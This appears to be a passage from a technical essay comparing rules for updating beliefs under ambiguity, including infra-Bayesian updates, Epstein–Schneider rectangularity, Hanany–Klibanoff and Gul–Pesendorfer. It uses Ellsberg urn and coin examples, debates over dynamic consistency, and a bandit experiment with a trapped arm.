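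The two-coin problem is different, because one unknown bias p governs the second coin whether the fair coin lands heads or tails. The probability of a match is p after heads and 1 − p after tails. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add distributions with a bias of p after heads and a different bias p′ after tails. The prior probability of a match is then

1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p′),

which is 0 if p = 0 and p′ = 1, and 1 if p = 1 and p′ = 0. It was exactly 1/2 in the original set, and now it can be anything from 0 to 1. Looking at the fair coin can no longer widen the interval, because the interval is already as wide as possible.

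The agent now values the bet on a match at 0 from the beginning, so it keeps its 0.4 and never makes a plan that it would later break. But it has given up a bet with an expected payoff of 0.5 under every distribution in its original set. In the distribution that makes the bet worthless, the second coin always lands opposite to the first, although the agent knows that neither toss affects the other.

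The result is no better for the urn. For an agent that will learn whether the marble is yellow, the smallest rectangular set containing the original one allows any probability of "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1, and any probability of red given "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1. The probability of red can then be as low as 1/9, although the agent knows that thirty of the ninety marbles are red. The worst-case value of betting on blue or yellow drops from 2/3 to 0, while that of betting on red or yellow stays at 1/3. This reverses the ranking that the original set was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal with a narrower set, and conclude from it that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

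They also separate the set of probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The second set may contain extra distributions, included only to make backward induction work. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* recommends a similar enlargement for a panel of experts, such as climate scientists, advising on policy. The panel should add beliefs until it reaches the smallest rectangular set. In a problem like the one with two coins, this would add opinions that none of the experts holds.

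A set that is rectangular for one schedule may not be for another. The urn's original set is rectangular for an agent that will learn whether the marble is red, and the two-coin set is rectangular for an agent that sees the second coin first. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) objects that such a restriction leaves the theory unable to analyse agents that choose what to learn, such as one deciding whether to look at the fair coin. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* defends restrictions of this kind with a version of dynamic consistency compatible with consequentialism. On its account, free information has negative value only if it compromises other information the agent had expected to receive.

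Another option is to require consistency only for certain kinds of information. According to *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency*, maximin preferences satisfy a weak form of dynamic consistency when the information reduces imprecision, for instance by revealing something about the urn's composition. Such information divides the credal set into parts, and the worst case over the whole set is the lowest of the worst cases over the parts. So if f is at least as good as f′ in every part, it is at least as good overall. Information about which marble someone drew does not divide the set in this way.

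### Honouring the branches that did not happen

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, deliberately gives up consequentialism. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, Machina's agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones by conditioning on the risks it has already borne, so the two always lead to the same choices. In the coin bet, an agent that sees heads has borne the risk of tails, and for Machina that risk can still matter after it has passed. Edward McClennen (1990) reaches similar behaviour with a resolute agent, which settles on a plan and later carries it out because it settled on it.

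Machina worked with known probabilities. Machina and David Schmeidler (1992) extended the idea to cases without known probabilities, in the form that Epstein and Le Breton used. For a maximin agent, this extension gives the infra-Bayesian ranking.

Hanany and Klibanoff think McClennen's formal definition of dynamic consistency demands too much, because it requires whatever is best after an event to have been part of a best plan beforehand. Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once the agent knows that A occurred, the best allocation is to have put everything on A, but that may have been a bad plan before the agent knew. Hanany and Klibanoff's own condition compares the chosen plan only with feasible alternatives that pay the same if the event does not occur.

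They also want the updated belief to be a set of ordinary distributions, and they prove that no such set can always preserve the agent's whole ranking, even if the set depends on the plan and the available options. In the urn example, suppose yellow pays 0.3. The worst composition for a plan then has no blue marbles if blue pays more than 0.3, and no yellow marbles if blue pays less. After "not yellow", a set of distributions over red and blue can switch from one worst case to another only where red and blue pay the same, so it can't represent a switch where blue pays 0.3 and red pays some other amount.

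Hanany and Klibanoff therefore require only that the plan the agent chose should still be among the best continuations. Their construction has four steps:

1. List the feasible alternatives that pay the same as the plan outside A.
2. Find the distributions in the original set under which the plan does at least as well as every one of these alternatives.
3. Choose one of these distributions, r, and condition it on A.
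4. If desired, add other conditioned distributions, provided that the plan is worth at least as much under each of them as it is under r.

The plan then does worst under r. No alternative does better than the plan under r, and an alternative's worst case cannot exceed its value under r, so no alternative has a better worst case than the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a suitable r exists if the plan was a maximin choice, every distribution gives A a positive probability, and the agent can choose any mixture of its options.

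The most inclusive version adds as many distributions as step 4 permits for any choice of r. In the urn example with the 0.6 hedge, an agent that planned to bet on red because yellow pays 0 keeps the compositions with at most twenty blue marbles. If yellow pays 1 and the agent planned to bet on blue, it keeps those with at least forty-five blue marbles.

An agent that carries offsets keeps every composition with the same weight in both cases and changes only the offsets, so its weights still reflect what it knows about the urn. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent can keep using ordinary probabilities, but it discards compositions because they count against its plan rather than because of evidence against them.

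The updated set must also depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose yellow pays 0.3 and the plan pays 0.7 on red and 0.3 on blue. The agent can also choose either alternative in one row of this table, or mix the options:

| First alternative | Second alternative | Lowest probability of red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on red, 0.2 on blue | 0.6 on red, 0.4 on blue | exactly 0.5 |
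| 0.85 on red, 0.2 on blue | 0.55 on red, 0.4 on blue | exactly 0.4 |

The plan is the maximin choice in both rows. If the lowest probability of red were higher than the number in the last column, the agent would switch to the first alternative, and if it were lower, to the second. No single set works for both rows. Hanany and Klibanoff prove in general that any rule of their kind must depend on the feasible options.

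In the first row, the plan was worth 0.43 before the news and each alternative 0.40, but after the news all three are worth 0.5. The agent can still follow its plan, but it no longer has a reason to prefer it. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a rule that returns sets of distributions cannot always avoid such ties. The infra-Bayesian agent still strictly prefers the plan in both rows, and it needs to know only that yellow would have paid 0.3.

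### Planning around one's own reversals

An agent can also accept that its preferences will change and plan accordingly. At each decision, it chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. The economist Robert Strotz described this strategy in 1955–56 for people whose tastes change over time. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) applies it to agents whose preferences reverse because of ambiguity.

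In Siniscalchi's version of the urn problem, the agent first chooses between a safe option and a bet. Yellow pays 1 under both. If the marble is not yellow, the safe option pays 1/2. An agent that chose the bet picks red or blue after learning that the marble is not yellow. The best plan is to bet on blue, but an agent that uses full conditioning foresees that it would switch to red, which would make the bet worth only 1/3. It therefore takes the safe option, which is worth 1/2. If yellow pays 0 instead, the agent plans to bet on red and would not switch, so it takes the bet.

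Siniscalchi shows that initial preferences among decision trees are enough to describe such an agent, without the common picture of several selves playing a game against one another. Suppose an agent prefers a tree that allows only a bet on blue to one that allows only a bet on red, but is indifferent between the red-only tree and one that allows both bets. Since adding the bet on blue doesn't improve the red-only tree, the agent must expect not to choose blue later. When the agent expects to be indifferent later, it breaks the tie using its preferences from the previous stage. The theory works with any update rule, including full conditioning.

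Foresight limits the damage from a reversal but does not remove it. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, an agent bets on whether an outcome will be high or low, and can first observe a signal. The agent's set of beliefs contains two distributions and their mixtures. With one choice of numbers, the signal and the outcome are both high with probability 0.8 under the first distribution, and both low with probability 0.8 under the second. Under each distribution, a high signal with a low outcome has probability 0.1, as does a low signal with a high outcome.

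A winning bet pays 1, so a plan of following the signal is worth 0.8 under every distribution. After a high signal, however, the second distribution makes a low outcome certain. Under full conditioning, the worst-case value is then 0 for betting on "high" and about 0.11 for betting on "low", so the agent bets against the signal. It does the same after a low signal. If the agent foresees this, it values betting after seeing the signal at 0.2, compared with 0.1 for betting without seeing it. It would therefore pay at most 0.1 for the signal, which would be worth 0.7 if the agent could commit to following it.

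Siniscalchi argues that an agent like this faces a trade-off between information and commitment, and can rationally refuse free information when having it would lead to a bad enough choice. The infra-Bayesian agent does not face this trade-off here. After a high signal, its offset is 0 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second. Betting on "high" is worth 0.8 under both, while betting on "low" is worth only 0.1 under the first, so the agent bets on "high".

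### Settling how probable the evidence was

Maximin agents reverse their plans partly because the distributions in their credal set assign different probabilities to the evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer remove these differences before updating. Their method applies to credal sets that an agent can describe by assigning weights to groups of states, without saying how each weight divides within its group. In the urn, red has a weight of 1/3, and blue and yellow together have a weight of 2/3. When the agent is going to learn whether the marble is yellow, it first divides the shared weight between "yellow" and "not yellow" in proportion to the number of states from the group in each. Blue and yellow then get 1/3 each. The result is a "proxy" belief that gives the evidence an exact probability, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. After "not yellow", red and blue each have a probability of 1/2.

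Gul and Pesendorfer designed the rule so that not all news can be bad news. If a payoff would be worth at most c after every possible result, it must be worth at most c now. Under full conditioning, dilation can violate this. In one of their examples, someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be labeled R or G, then draws a second ball from the urn with that label. Each urn holds twelve balls, each either red or green. The R urn has at least four red balls and at least two green, and the G urn has at least four green and at least two red.

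The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if the first ball was R. Before the agent sees the second ball, the bet is worth 1/2. Under full conditioning, it is worth 1/3 if the second ball is red and 1/6 if it is green, so either result lowers the bet's value. Under the proxy rule, the bet is worth 7/12 after red and 5/12 after green.

The proxy rule keeps consequentialism and gives up reduction instead. The agent evaluates each plan by backward induction, so a plan's value depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose an agent wins if a fair coin lands heads and a ball is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is green, and it has no information about the ball's colour. The bet is worth 1/2 if the agent learns the colour first, because winning then depends only on the fair coin, but it is worth 0 if the agent sees the coin first.

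This agent never wants to bind itself to a plan, because it already values each plan as it will later. In the urn with the 0.6 hedge, it plans to take the hedge whether yellow pays 0 or 1, and it does so. But the hedge guarantees an expected value of 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, while the best plans guarantee 1/3 and 2/3. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the states. If it distinguished light blue from dark blue, blue would count as two of the three non-red states, and the probability of blue after "not yellow" would rise from 1/2 to 4/7. Gul and Pesendorfer's symmetry condition gives the states equal weights, and they note that a version without it could use unequal ones.

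In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) models an agent with a benchmark distribution, which is its best guess, and a set of others that it cannot rule out. In the basic model, the agent is neutral toward ambiguity, so it maximizes expected value under the benchmark rather than in the worst case. After an event, it keeps the same distributions as under maximum-likelihood updating. It then updates these and selects the one closest to the Bayesian update of its benchmark, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

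In one of Suleymanov's examples, the agent also knows that the urn has at least twenty blue marbles and ten yellow ones. (The original has green in place of yellow.) The benchmark gives red, blue and yellow probabilities of 1/3, 4/9 and 2/9. If the agent learns that the marble is not yellow, it moves to the composition with fifty blue marbles and gives blue a probability of 5/8, instead of the 4/7 that Bayes' rule would give. If it learns that the marble is not red, it applies Bayes' rule to its benchmark and keeps its plans, because every distribution in the set gave this news the same probability.

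The rule does not take unrealized branches into account and always returns a single distribution. It is not dynamically consistent when the news has no exact probability. In the original urn, with a benchmark of 1/3 for each colour, an agent that planned to choose a prize of 1 on red over a prize of 0.9 on blue switches to blue after learning that the ball is not yellow. Suleymanov aims to explain how people depart from Bayes' rule, for example by neglecting base rates or by reading contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which about one in five ambiguity-neutral subjects violated dynamic consistency.

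In the table below, "ignores unrealized branches" means that the updated preferences do not depend on payoffs outside the event. A rule "needs the payoff function" if the agent cannot update its belief without knowing its plan's payoffs.

| Rule | Respects the plan | Ignores unrealized branches | Returns a set of probabilities | Needs the payoff function | Restricts the prior set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
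| Full conditioning | not in general | yes | yes | no | no |
| Infra-Bayesian update, with g from the plan | yes, the whole ranking | no | no, a set of a-measures | yes, outside the event | no |
| Epstein and Schneider | yes, on one schedule of news | yes | yes | no | yes, to rectangular sets |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | yes, the plan stays among the best | no | yes | yes, and the feasible options | no |
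| Machina | yes, the whole ranking | no | no, only a ranking | yes, outside the event | no |
| Siniscalchi, with full conditioning | yes, but only plans it expects to follow | yes | yes | no, only for planning | no |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | yes, if it values plans stage by stage | yes | yes | no | yes, to weights on groups of states |
| Suleymanov | only if the event has an exact probability | yes | no, one distribution | no | yes, and adds a benchmark |

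## What the updated belief no longer provides

The result of an infra-Bayesian update is harder to share than an ordinary probability. Its offsets contain one agent's payoffs under that agent's plan, so an agent with different payoffs or a different plan would need different offsets. By contrast, a weather service can publish a 30 percent chance of rain, and a farmer and an airline can each combine that number with their own costs.

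### Beliefs that depend on payoffs

In the earlier example with p and q, the agent chose between a gamble and a safe 0.2, and would have received 0.5 if the event had not occurred. Suppose a second agent holds the same set, observes the same event and faces the same two options, but would have received nothing if the event had not occurred.

| Payoff if the event had not occurred | Weight and offset, p | Weight and offset, q | Choice |
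|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 and 0 | 0.04 and 0.96 | gamble |
| 0 | 50 and 0 | 1 and 0 | play safe |

Each agent follows its own best plan. If the first agent used the second's updated belief, it would play safe, and the worst-case value of its policy would fall from 0.496 to 0.35. If the prior had been a single distribution, both agents would have reached the same updated belief.

A forecaster could still publish the credal set from before the update along with the event, since neither contains payoffs, and let each reader supply their own off-event payoff g. The readers would then have to keep track of states that everyone knows did not occur. The offset reduces all those states to one number for each distribution, but that number is generally not enough to calculate the offset for a different payoff function.

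### Remembering the plan

The agent needs to know what it would have done under other observations to calculate the offset. It can then forget that part of its plan and keep only the offset.

An agent that forgets too early what it would have done in the other branch can end up with a worse policy. Suppose that, in the problem with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the coin lands heads and the agent no longer knows what it would have said after tails. It assigns probability w to having planned to say "tails", which was the better plan. The offset is then 0.5 × w in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst-case value is 0.5 × w for saying "tails" now and 0.25 for saying "heads", so the agent says "tails" only if w is above one half. If it has no probability for its own plan and assumes the worst, it says "heads". An agent that had planned to say "tails" however the coin landed then ends up with a policy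 worth 0.25 instead of 0.5.

An agent that remembers its whole plan can follow it without updating. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that an agent with an ordinary credal set can decide its whole policy in advance and carry it out, and that the purpose of the more general objects was to allow a dynamically consistent update. The update is useful when the agent has decided what it would do on the other branches but not on this one, because it lets the agent compare continuations without going through the other branches again. Kosoy has since expressed doubt that the framework's guarantees depend on a good update rule, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

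### What a belief that is not crisp claims

A credal set is correct if it contains the true distribution. It is less clear what would make a set of a-measures correct, and updating a crisp belief generally produces a set of a-measures that no credal set can replace.

Rohin Shah, who was summarising the 2020 series for a newsletter, illustrated the problem with a sequence of bits. Fair coins determine the bits in even positions, and another agent chooses those in odd positions. You cannot model that agent, but you suspect that it slightly favours 1. Risk aversion might lead you to bet a little on 1, whereas Knightian uncertainty about the odd positions would lead you not to bet at all. Shah asked whether a set of a-measures represents risk aversion or Knightian uncertainty.

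Kosoy answered that if utility is linear in money, an agent with a crisp belief can always choose optimally by staking either everything or nothing on a single bet. At a stake of zero, every distribution gives the same value, and from there the worst case changes in proportion to the stake. Offsets make intermediate stakes possible. For example, suppose the probability that a bit is 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and an unrelated fair coin decides what the agent can do. On tails it gets a ticket that pays 0.5 if the bit is 0. On heads it gets 0.5 in cash and can stake any amount x of that on 1 at even odds. After heads, the raw values are

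0.45 − 0.3x if the probability of 1 is 0.2, and 0.3 + 0.3x if it is 0.8.

The worst case is highest where these are equal, so the agent stakes 0.25, half its cash. Under full conditioning it would stake nothing.

This agent bets as Shah's cautious bettor would, but for a different reason. Its interval for the bit is symmetric around one half, and it bets on 1 only because it would have held a ticket on 0 if the coin had landed tails. If the ticket had paid on 1, it would have staked the same amount on 0. Shah worried that one might be choosing a-measures to rationalise behaviour instead of deriving behaviour from the facts. Appel's reply partly supports this. By the duality theorem, a worst case over some set of a-measures can reproduce any sufficiently well-behaved form of risk aversion, so the existence of such a set is little evidence about the world. Appel advised putting a suspicion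 about the odd bits into the prior as a separate, more definite hypothesis. The agent would then bet on them occasionally, and stop if it kept losing.

Kosoy interprets a belief through the guarantees it gives the agent. Under a crisp belief, the agent is guaranteed a certain expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing otherwise. Under a belief that is not crisp, the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution. In the coin problem after heads, the normalized offset is 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" has a worst-case value of 0.5. Subtracting each offset from that value gives the expected utility the agent can count on from then on, which is at least 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS but only 0 in COPY. Kosoy therefore suggests reading a belief that is not crisp as a fuzzy property, which the true distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree.

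Kosoy says there is a formal way to assign these degrees for three classes of infradistribution. Each class corresponds to a condition on the a-measures that can supply the worst case. For each class, the table shows one natural way to define the degrees and a kind of update that leads from a credal set to that class. Weights and offsets are normalized, and A is the observed event.

| Class | Condition | Arises when | Degree of membership |
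|---|---|---|---|
| c-additive | every weight is 1 | every distribution gave A the same probability | 1 minus the offset, or 0 if that is negative |
| cohomogeneous | weight and offset add up to 1 | the off-event payoff is 1 everywhere | p(A) divided by the upper probability of A |
| homogeneous | every offset is 0 | the off-event payoff is 0 everywhere | the lower probability of A divided by p(A) |

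The fuzzy reading works best when the off-event payoff is 1. A distribution's degree of membership is then its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gave the event divided by the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it. When the off-event payoff is 0, distributions that gave the event a lower probability have a higher degree of membership. In the example with p and q, q gave the event a probability of 0.01 and belongs fully, while p gave it 0.5 and belongs only to degree 1/50.

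When every distribution predicted the evidence equally well, the degrees depend only on the agent's plan, and the agent has learned nothing about which environment is real. In the coin problem, an agent that planned to say "tails" after tails assigns degree 1 to REVERSE HEADS and 0.5 to COPY, while an agent that planned to say "heads" after tails assigns 0.5 to REVERSE HEADS and 1 to COPY.

Many ordinary plans lead to beliefs outside all three classes. If yellow pays 0.5 in Ellsberg's urn, the belief after "not yellow" has two extreme a-measures, one with total weight 1/2 and offset 1/2 and the other with total weight 3/2 and offset 0, so it meets none of the three conditions. The varying lower bound still holds here, as it does in general, but it is a guarantee about payoffs. It also measures how well the evidence supports a distribution only in special cases. Shah agreed with Kosoy about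 the mathematics, remained confused about its philosophical meaning, and suggested leaving the philosophy alone for a while.

### Should the later self obey the earlier one?

A reader of the 2020 introduction questioned the coin problem. After heads, full conditioning leaves the later self indifferent, while the earlier self still considers "tails" better. The reader did not see why the earlier self is right and the later one wrong. The conflict could equally show that the earlier ranking was mistaken.

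The reader sharpened the objection by letting "heads" earn 0.1 instead of 0 in REVERSE HEADS when the coin lands heads.

| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: match the coin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plan: always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads", after heads | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Say "tails", after heads | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best plan is still to always say "tails", and the infra-Bayesian agent follows it. But under full conditioning, shown in the last two rows, "heads" now has the higher value. Switching to "heads" raises the worst case on the heads branch from 0 to 0.1, but lowers the worst case of the whole policy from 0.5 to 0.3.

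The reader also asked why the agent takes the worst case over environments rather than outcomes, since the worst outcome of always saying "tails" is being in COPY when the coin lands heads. Appel replied that guarding against the worst outcome would sacrifice too much overall utility, whereas guarding against the worst expected value leads to policies that do acceptably on average in every environment. His reply explains how to treat a coin before it lands, but it does not settle the main objection, because the last two rows of the table also use expected values. They differ from the first two only in ignoring a result that the agent now knows did not occur.

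On the main point, Kosoy answered that one could say the same about Bayesianism. Since priors are subjective, one could ask why present beliefs should follow from past ones by Bayes' rule. Kosoy still thought it worth asking how an agent would update if its earlier self could make all its later selves act in the way the earlier self considers best. A Bayesian would use Bayes' rule, and a maximin agent would use the infra-Bayesian update.

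The comparison is limited because a Bayesian that conditions on heads and ignores tails still ranks continuations as its earlier self did, so it can follow the earlier self's plan without choosing an option it now ranks lower. The maximin agent's earlier and later rankings conflict, and Kosoy's argument does not by itself give the later self a reason to prefer the earlier ranking.

Kosoy's other reason comes from learning theory, which judges an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. Researchers define regret bounds from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that point of view. This is a strong reason for someone designing a learning agent, but a weaker one for a person who has just seen the coin and does not already accept the prior as the standard.

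Appel argued from commitment, asking what the reader would do in counterfactual mugging and whether someone told about the game in advance would pay for a mechanism that forced them to hand over the $100. In the reader's variant of the coin problem, an agent that expects to switch to "heads" would pay up to 0.2 to bind itself to "tails". Kosoy told Filan that classical decision theories would recommend committing in advance in this situation if possible, but need an external mechanism to do so because they have no internal one. The infra-Bayesian update supplies an internal mechanism. However, someone can accept that committing beforehand would be wise and still deny that an agent that has not committed has a reason to act as if it had. The reader rejects the premise that the best plan remains the standard once the coin has landed, while Appel and Kosoy reject consequentialism and its premise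 that only payoffs still within reach can matter.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz makes a philosophical case for some ties to an earlier self. Schwarz argues that agents whose evidence comes to reveal less about their position in the world should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported. Dropping them would foreseeably make the agents' beliefs less accurate and expose them to bets that guarantee a loss. On this view, rational belief can depend on more than present evidence. The coin problem is different because the later self has more evidence than the earlier one, and an offset preserves a payoff rather than a belief the agent once had reason to hold.

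Someone who shares the reader's intuitions can still be consistent. Kosoy notes that if hypotheses can depend on the utility function, ordinary maximin can reproduce minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. One way is to give each environment an initial offset of 1 minus the highest value that any policy earns there, which is 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. In the variant, matching the coin is then worth 0.55 in the worst case and always saying "tails" is worth 0.5. The agent plans to say "heads" after heads, and does so. In the original problem both plans are worth 0.5, and after heads the agent is indifferent, as the reader was. The drawback is that the agent's belief depends on payoffs even before it has observed anything.

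### Changing one's mind without a plan for it

All of this assumes that the earlier self foresaw the observation. The researcher Abram Demski presents a broader challenge to the authority of the prior, based on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On the usual Bayesian view, every rational change of belief comes from learning some proposition A with certainty and conditioning on it. Jeffrey began by allowing uncertain observations. If a glimpse of a cloth in dim light makes you 80 percent confident that it is red, no proposition that you learned for certain need explain the number. When the probability of A changes to c in this way, a Jeffrey update sets the probability of any B to

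c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A).

For instance, if 90 percent of red cloths and 40 percent of the others are wool, the probability that this cloth is wool becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

Radical probabilism, Jeffrey's name for the wider view, also allows the conditional probabilities to change. The standard argument for Bayes' rule shows that if an agent updates any other way, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski points out that the bookmaker must know in advance how the agent will update. If neither the bookmaker nor the agent knows, the agent can move from almost any beliefs to almost any others without being irrational, although it cannot raise a probability from 0.

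The agent's current probability must still equal its expected future probability, and its beliefs must eventually settle. If its probability kept swinging above and below some value forever, a bookmaker could repeatedly sell the agent bets when the probability was high and buy them back when it was low.

Demski values this freedom because an agent can reach better conclusions by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. It also helps when the prior leaves out the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence in the two hypotheses will swing back and forth forever. A radical probabilist can notice the pattern and stop reacting so strongly to each toss. An infra-Bayesian could instead include in its prior the hypothesis that the probability lies somewhere between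 1/3 and 2/3, which is true of this coin.

Radical probabilism does not show that the reader of the coin problem is right, though. According to Demski, an agent that knows in advance how it would respond to some information must use Bayes' rule or a Jeffrey update when that information arrives, and the agent in the coin problem had considered heads from the start. Only agents that do not know how they will change their minds are free to update in other ways. Demski thus rejects the premise that the prior already accounts for everything the agent may come to think.

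Kosoy accepts that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust the later self's reasoning over its own, and that this calls for some form of radical probabilism. But Kosoy sees these changes in belief as updates on hidden evidence. An agent can treat the result of a calculation as an observation, and if its belief covers the calculation as well as the outside world, the standard rule applies. Demski agrees that one can often describe the changes this way, but prefers a theory that does not have to specify the hidden evidence. Kosoy also doubts that vulnerability to Dutch books matters if nobody in the agent's environment can offer the bets.

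Unlike the Bayesian version, the infra-Bayesian version of Kosoy's answer requires the agent to know what its plan would have earned if the result of a calculation had been different. The agent can work this out for a calculation it decided to run. But if it reaches a conclusion it never thought of as a possibility, its plan includes no alternatives to that conclusion, so the update formula has no off-event payoff to use.

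Another commenter on the introduction questioned how much consistency an agent of limited ability needs. Such an agent may have to change its model fundamentally when it meets situations the model did not cover, and may never be able to return to the old one. The commenter thought the best arguments for dynamic consistency were Dutch book arguments, which require the agent to return to something close to where it started. It might therefore be enough to require that inconsistency not lose the agent too much utility. This weaker requirement would also suit a theory meant to describe people, who are not usually dynamically consistent. Kosoy replied that agents of limited ability can be dynamically consistent, depending on how limited they are, and saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the formalism already meets. Simplified updates might still make sense for particular learning algorithms.

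The commenter's premise about Dutch books does not fit the examples here. In the variant of the coin problem, an agent that switches to "heads" lowers its policy's worst-case value from 0.5 to 0.3 in a single round, without a bookmaker or a return to the start. But both values come from the earlier self's model. If that model left out the agent's current situation, the earlier self made no plan for it, and there is no such loss to calculate.

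## Running the rule in a learning agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first infra-Bayesian learning agent that runs as a program. It works mainly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, without knowing how often each arm pays.

### What the program stores

The program stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures. A full infradistribution contains infinitely many, but the program can drop any that are not needed to find the worst case. Suppose one a-measure has a weight of 0.2 on the observed event and an offset of 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.6 and an offset of 0.1. The mixture halfway between them has a weight of 0.4 and an offset of 0.3. For a sure payoff x in the event, the three give values of 0.5 + 0.2x, 0.1 + 0.6x and 0.3 + 0.4x. The third value is the average of the other two,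 so it is never lower than both. The program therefore keeps only the extreme members, which are like the corners of a polygon.

Because the raw update is linear, the program can update the whole set by updating its extreme points. Full conditioning needs only these points too, but the infra-Bayesian program also stores a scale factor and an offset for each one.

The list can still grow quickly if the agent has a prior over several hypotheses. The program merges them into a single infradistribution, with one a-measure for each way of picking one member from every hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two extreme members each give up to 1,024 a-measures. The theorem on priors implies that an agent could instead update the hypotheses separately and store twenty a-measures and ten weights.

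Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over infinite sequences of results, which the program has to compress. For an arm with a fixed payout probability, it needs only the number of pulls and rewards. For example, if the payout probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, three rewards in four pulls, in any order, raise the chance that it is 0.7 to about 0.84.

In each round, the program goes through four steps:

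1. It calculates the worst-case expected payoff of every policy on a list of candidates. A policy here gives a probability of pulling each arm.
2. It picks the policy with the highest value and draws an arm from it.
3. It observes the result and applies the raw update to every a-measure, setting the off-event payoff g equal to the payoff function f that it is maximizing.
4. It normalizes the set.

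Setting g to f is meant to supply the off-event payoff that dynamic consistency requires. The number of candidate policies also adds to the computation. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 policies to evaluate for two arms and 92,378 for ten. These problems are still easy in one respect because they are stateless. A pull does not change the situation the agent faces in the next round, so a policy only has to cover one choice at a time.

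### One a-measure, and arms that may change

Aryal and colleagues first checked the program against an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. They gave both agents the same prior over payout probabilities and stored the program's belief as a single a-measure. With the same random seeds, the two agents behaved identically. This checks the code but cannot distinguish the infra-Bayesian update from full conditioning, because the offset cancels when there is only one a-measure.

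In the next experiment, the payout probabilities could change every round, and the agent knew only their limits. Arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because that arm's lowest possible payout probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. It does this even if arm 1 has paid more often for a long time, since an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive and might lower its payout probability as soon as the agent switches.

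Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of extreme probabilities. A Bayesian agent that settles on arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per round relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3. But the comparison depends on the chosen priors. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull arm 2.

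The update makes no difference to the choice here. The probabilities can take any allowed values in each round, whatever happened before, so the credal set is rectangular and full conditioning ranks the arms the same way. The update also makes no difference in their version of Newcomb's problem, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and has nothing to learn.

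### The trap bandit

The most striking results come from a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, that is all the agent has to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent gives equal probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms, but assigns no probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues give the Bayesian agents a probability for this, set either correctly or badly wrong. Some of the Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they pull the arm with the highest expected payoff. Others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is an agent's shortfall from what the best policy would earn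 in expectation with full knowledge of the world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
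| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other, so each pull adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulls the trapped arm more than sixty times, because only a catastrophe convinces it that the world is risky. About 37 percent of such agents would get through all 100 pulls without a catastrophe, for a regret of 960.

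In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward, but then avoids that better arm for the rest of the run.

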